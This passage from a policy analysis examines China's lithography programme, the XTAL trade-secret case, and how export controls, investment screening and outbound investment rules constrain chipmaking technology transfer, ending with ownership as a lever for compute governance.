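Low and colleagues base their estimate of when China could begin commercial production on how long ASML took. The estimate depends heavily on which ASML machine the Shenzhen prototype resembles. ASML had its first working prototype in 2001, shipped early machines to researchers in 2006, released a one-watt prototype system in 2010 and began commercial production in 2019. If China's prototype of early 2025 is at the stage of the 2001 machine, the same pace leads to commercial production in 2043. The date is 2038 if the prototype is comparable to the 2006 machines, and 2034 if it is comparable to the 2010 system.

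China could develop EUV lithography faster than ASML did because it can skip some of ASML's dead ends. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work for ASML, told Reuters that China was not "starting from zero" and that success was a matter of time. AI may also speed up development. ASML reports that deep learning could cut one simulation of gas flow in its light source from 24 hours to seconds, and Chinese engineers can use such methods too. But ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and China has to replace many of them at once. The late 2030s seem a reasonable central guess for commercial Chinese EUV, with a real chance of the early 2030s.

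Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are futile. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University thinks state projects are under pressure to show results and attract more money. Both were speaking to Jo about public announcements, so their explanations fit Langdao better than the Shenzhen prototype, which China tried to hide.

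DUV machines could help Chinese AI chipmakers sooner. A state-backed company in Shanghai has reportedly started to mass-produce immersion DUV machines and plans about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026). ASML ships about 130 a year. The Chinese machines still rely on Japan for some critical parts and have yet to be proven in production. A month before that news, Low and colleagues did not expect large-scale commercial use at 7 nanometres until the mid-2030s. Five deliveries would not contradict that forecast, but 20 machines in steady use by the end of 2027 would suggest the date is too late.

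China's DUV effort benefited from Focuslight's takeover of LIMO, a foreign company. Blocking that sale would not have affected the EUV machine in Shenzhen, which needs mirrors rather than LIMO's homogenizers.

### XTAL: theft without a takeover

Employees can also take technology with them illegally. In 2015 several ASML employees in Silicon Valley stole software for mask optimisation, which adjusts the pattern on a lithography mask so it prints correctly on the wafer. They used it at a new company, XTAL, and planned to sell a competing product to one of ASML's customers in South Korea. ASML sued in 2016, and a California jury found against XTAL in November 2018.

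When a Dutch newspaper linked the case to Chinese espionage, ASML (2019) rejected the idea that it had been "victim of a national conspiracy". Its chief executive, Peter Wennink, blamed a handful of employees who wanted to enrich themselves. They had various nationalities, and XTAL's money came from both South Korea and China. ASML had a reason to play down any role of the Chinese state, because it wanted to keep selling to China, but the target customer was South Korean, which fits a private motive.

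Later events look less private. Reuters, citing court documents, reports that a former ASML engineer who lost the case filed for bankruptcy and continues to work in Beijing with support from the Chinese government. The government could benefit from the theft even if it did not order it. ASML put the damages at $223 million in April 2019, while Reuters reports a judgment of $845 million that year. The larger sum is probably the court's final judgment, which followed the jury's award. ASML doubted that it could collect even $223 million from a bankrupt company.

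XTAL's founders took one piece of software, while the Shenzhen engineers brought years of experience with whole machines. Trade-secret law is better suited to cases like XTAL's, because a court can compare two programs but can hardly stop engineers from drawing on their memory of which designs failed.

### What each tool stops

Investment screening, export controls, outbound investment rules and trade-secret law each block a different route by which a rival can obtain technology. China's lithography programme has found a way around all four.

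| Tool | What it can stop | What China's programme does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Investment screening | The purchase of a supplier, or of a large enough stake | Hires the supplier's former engineers |
| Export controls | New machines, spare parts, technical data and service | Buys used parts and develops substitutes |
| Outbound investment rules | Money from home investors, and the advice that comes with it | Uses state funds |
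| Trade-secret law | The use of stolen information where a court can enforce its rulings | Employs people beyond the court's reach |

#### Sales, service and foreign-made machines

Unlike a screening decision, an export control can affect a machine that a customer already owns, because the machine needs constant servicing. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to Low and colleagues. ASML describes support teams that begin the day by reviewing the previous twelve hours' faults at a customer's plant. Without spare parts and engineers, output would fall gradually as machines broke down. Chinese plants would then have to repair the machines themselves, and the graduates who take them apart could help.

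Export controls also reach foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule. The US Commerce Department applies the rule to a foreign-made machine based on how it was made and where it is going. Under the December 2024 version, a machine can meet the first condition merely because it contains a chip from a plant that uses American equipment. Almost every chip plant does, and almost every modern machine contains chips, so whether the rule applies usually depends on the destination. The rule covers certain chipmaking machines bound for China and a wider range bound for particular Chinese plants on the US blacklist.

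This gives Washington theoretical authority over nearly all advanced chipmaking equipment, whoever owns the manufacturer, but the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries are exempt. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not. The United States could withdraw the exemption without owning any of ASML, so American ownership of a Dutch supplier would add less power than it seems to. It would still make orders easier to enforce, because the parent company's managers and assets would be in the United States.

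#### Smuggling and a disputed EUV machine

Export controls work only if officials can find violations. In June 2026, according to a Bloomberg story cited by Gore-Langton (2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*), US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's executives that Washington believed an EUV machine might be operating in China. ASML denied it and called the rumours "inaccurate and damaging to our reputation" (Shilov, 2026, *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*).

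The US government has published no evidence for the claim. ASML should know where its machines are, since each weighs up to 180 tonnes and needs regular service. Parts would be easier to move, and Reuters had already reported that the Shenzhen team was buying them. The American suspicion and ASML's denial could both be sincere if officials had detected a machine partly assembled from ASML components.

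Chips are far easier to hide than lithography machines. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, is under investigation for possible export violations. The US *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) reports that seventeen people have been charged in six investigations over the smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. These prosecutions show that officials catch some smugglers, but not what share of the smuggling they catch.

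#### American money and advice

Outbound investment rules restrict what a country's own investors may do abroad. The American rules took effect in January 2025 under a 2023 executive order. They require Americans to notify the Treasury of some investments in Chinese chip and AI companies and forbid others, including those in companies that develop goods exclusively for EUV machines. An American venture fund therefore could not finance a Chinese company like Langdao. The order also targeted the "intangible benefits" that come with American money, such as management help and introductions to customers.

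Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which extends it beyond China to countries including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The US Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) proposed the detailed rules in October 2026, with comments due by 7 December. The proposal would still require Americans to report some investments and prohibit them from making others. The existing regulations apply until the Treasury adopts a final version.

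The Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months. This could mean the rules deter investors, investors had already lost interest in Chinese chips, or some investors do not report. The effect on lithography is probably small. China's national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its third phase in 2024, so a promising EUV project does not need American investors. American advice might be harder to replace, but the project's most valuable advisers were people it hired from ASML.

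### Blacklisting the buyers

The United States can also use export controls to discourage takeovers. On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department added Wise Road Capital and JAC Capital, Nexperia's first Chinese owners, to its Entity List alongside Wingtech. It said it listed them because they had helped the Chinese government acquire foreign companies with sensitive chipmaking capability in order to move that capability to China.

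The listing hardly affected Wise Road's and JAC's own supplies, because investment firms buy few American machines. It mainly hurts the companies they own or might buy. When the American rule on subsidiaries is in force, a listed fund that bought at least half of a toolmaker would cut it off from American parts and software, destroying much of the value the fund had paid for.

This affects sales that CFIUS cannot review. If Wise Road bid for a packaging company with no business in the United States, American officials could not block the purchase, but the target's managers would know they might lose their American suppliers. The Commerce Department does not have to wait for a bid, prove that a particular sale is dangerous or meet a review deadline.

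Blacklisting a buyer, however, also punishes companies it bought years earlier, along with their workers and customers, even if the purchase was legal and the government of the day did not object. Nexperia's managers faced this problem in 2025. Buyers can also avoid a blacklisting by setting up a new fund or keeping their stake below 50%. The fund that bought Anteryon was five months old, so no blacklist would have contained its name.

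### China's veto over other countries' takeovers

China can block acquisitions in which neither company is Chinese. Its market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, reviews mergers if the companies sell enough in China. Large chip-equipment companies nearly always do, because China is one of their biggest markets. The regulator reviews a merger's effect on competition, and the law also lets it consider the effect on China's economic development.

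In 2019 Applied Materials agreed to buy Kokusai Electric, a Japanese maker of furnaces that deposit thin films on wafers, for $2.2 billion, and it later raised its offer to $3.5 billion. All the other required authorities approved the purchase, but China's regulator had still not done so by March 2021, when Applied abandoned the deal and paid a $154 million termination fee. Intel gave up its $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower in 2023, also because China had not approved it. The regulator let both agreements expire without prohibiting either deal, much as Germany did with the bid for Siltronic.

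The companies could have completed these purchases without China's consent, but they would have risked fines and losing access to Chinese customers. That makes the veto strongest against the suppliers that sell most to China. Stricter export controls would weaken it over time, because a toolmaker that can't sell to China has less to lose there.

Applied later bought about 15% of Kokusai, a stake that did not require the same approval, and has similarly taken a minority stake in Besi. A full bid for Besi would almost certainly need Chinese clearance, since both companies sell equipment in China. China might refuse because an American parent could restrict Besi's sales there. If it did, the Dutch minister may never have to decide on the bid, and the Chinese veto would serve the Dutch interest by keeping Besi independent.

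### Do governments screen chokepoint suppliers more closely?

CFIUS keeps most of its cases confidential, so it is hard to tell whether governments choose cases for leverage. Li tries to get around this in a draft dissertation chapter, *Technological Interdependence and National Security-Related Investment Restrictions*, by using company filings, law-firm briefs and news reports to collect 700 CFIUS reviews from 2000 to 2023. Of these, 220 involved Chinese buyers. Li hypothesises that the government restricts foreign investment more when a company controls technology that a rival needs, and when officials have few other ways to influence that company.

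Li uses about 188,000 patent licences and transfers between Chinese and American firms to measure Chinese dependence on American companies. Li first scores Chinese firms by how much other innovative Chinese firms rely on their patents. An American company then gets a high score if many high-scoring Chinese firms use its patents. Qualcomm, for example, ranks near the top because it licenses to Huawei, ZTE and BYD. Counting patents alone would not capture this dependence, because a company can own hundreds of patents that no other firm wants.

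The statistical test covers Chinese purchases of stakes in listed American companies, or of whole companies, from 2000 to 2021. Li estimates that a target with no such patent links had a 51% chance of a CFIUS review, compared with 99% for the target with the highest score. Li also treats little talk of political risk in calls with investors as a sign of weak government influence over a company. Companies that talked about it least were about 8% more likely to face a review than those in the middle.

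These results support the idea that CFIUS pays attention to chokepoints, but they rest on little data. Li found 337 deals, but missing information reduced the samples to 121 for the main result and 81 for the tests that include political risk. A review also does not prove that officials targeted the company, because filing was usually voluntary and lawyers for a company with valuable patents may have been more likely to file as a precaution. Li could count only the reviews that became public, and reviews of prominent companies may be more likely to do so.

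Li also compares two chip companies that attracted Chinese buyers in 2016. Lattice, a maker of programmable chips, had 37 relevant patent agreements, and President Trump blocked its $1.3 billion sale to the investment firm Canyon Bridge in 2017. Kopin, a maker of small displays, had four, and Goertek bought about 10% of it without any sign of a CFIUS review, although Kopin supplied the US military. Li concludes that control of key technology mattered more than military ties. A simpler explanation is the size of the stakes. At the time, CFIUS could review only deals that gave a foreign buyer control. Canyon Bridge wanted all of Lattice, but Goertek's 10% of Kopin might not have counted as control. Li replies that the law defined control loosely enough for a review, but officials could still have considered a small stake less urgent.

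A more basic problem for chokepoint suppliers in chipmaking is that the measure detects dependence only when a company licenses or transfers patents to Chinese firms. Sales of finished products, such as Cymer's light sources, don't count, and a supplier that keeps its best technology secret could score zero even if every advanced chip plant depended on it. The study also leaves out buyers from other countries, so it can't explain why ASML's two American purchases went through.

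### Ownership as a lever for compute governance

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why governing AI through compute is promising: governments can detect large concentrations of chips, exclude people from using them, and count them, and a small number of companies control the supply chain. These reasons apply to hardware, but only partly to control over who owns a supplier.

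Only ASML makes EUV machines and only Zeiss makes their mirrors, so a government that decides who owns either company has influence over every advanced chip plant. But governments rarely get to use that influence, because ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf are well protected against takeovers. The companies that do come up for sale tend to have more rivals.

A change of owner is easy to detect when the target is publicly listed and the buyer wants the whole company. Small private purchases are harder to detect. CFIUS learned of the Emcore sale without a filing from the buyer, and the Dutch minister struggled to establish who controlled Anteryon. The transfer of knowledge after a purchase is harder still to detect, because inspectors who can count the machines in a factory can't observe what an engineer explains to a colleague from the parent company.

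Excluding a buyer works much better before a sale than after it. A chip left in a warehouse gives a rival no computing power, and a government can sometimes seize one sold by mistake. It can't recover know-how this way, as the forced sale of Emcore's old business showed. Screening also blocks only the acquisition, so the same buyer can still order the supplier's products unless an export control forbids it.

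The size of an ownership stake does not translate into an amount of computing power. An export rule can limit a chip's performance or the number of chips a country may import, and officials can estimate the effect. But nobody could calculate how many AI chips China gained when a Suzhou fund bought 73% of Anteryon, or how many it would lose if the fund had to sell. This makes it difficult to decide how much a government should give up to block a purchase.

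Influence over how people use AI chips is the hardest thing to obtain through a chokepoint supplier. ASML sells machines to TSMC, which makes processors for Nvidia, whose chips go to cloud companies that rent them to AI developers. The same machines print processors for phones and data centres. An owner of ASML with access to a machine's data could tell how many wafers a plant was exposing, but not which AI models would later run on the chips. The owner could threaten to withhold machines unless TSMC turned away a certain customer, but such a threat would endanger the supply of nearly all advanced chips to influence one developer.

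Chip designers and cloud companies are better placed to enforce rules on use. A designer can build in a feature that reports roughly where a chip is, and a cloud company knows who is renting its processors. If a foreign company bought an American designer, CFIUS could require the buyer to keep such a feature. But CFIUS can impose conditions only to address risks created by the purchase, so it could not use the review to write general rules for AI. Those would have to come from export licences, contracts or new laws, which could apply to every designer, whether or not it had a foreign buyer.
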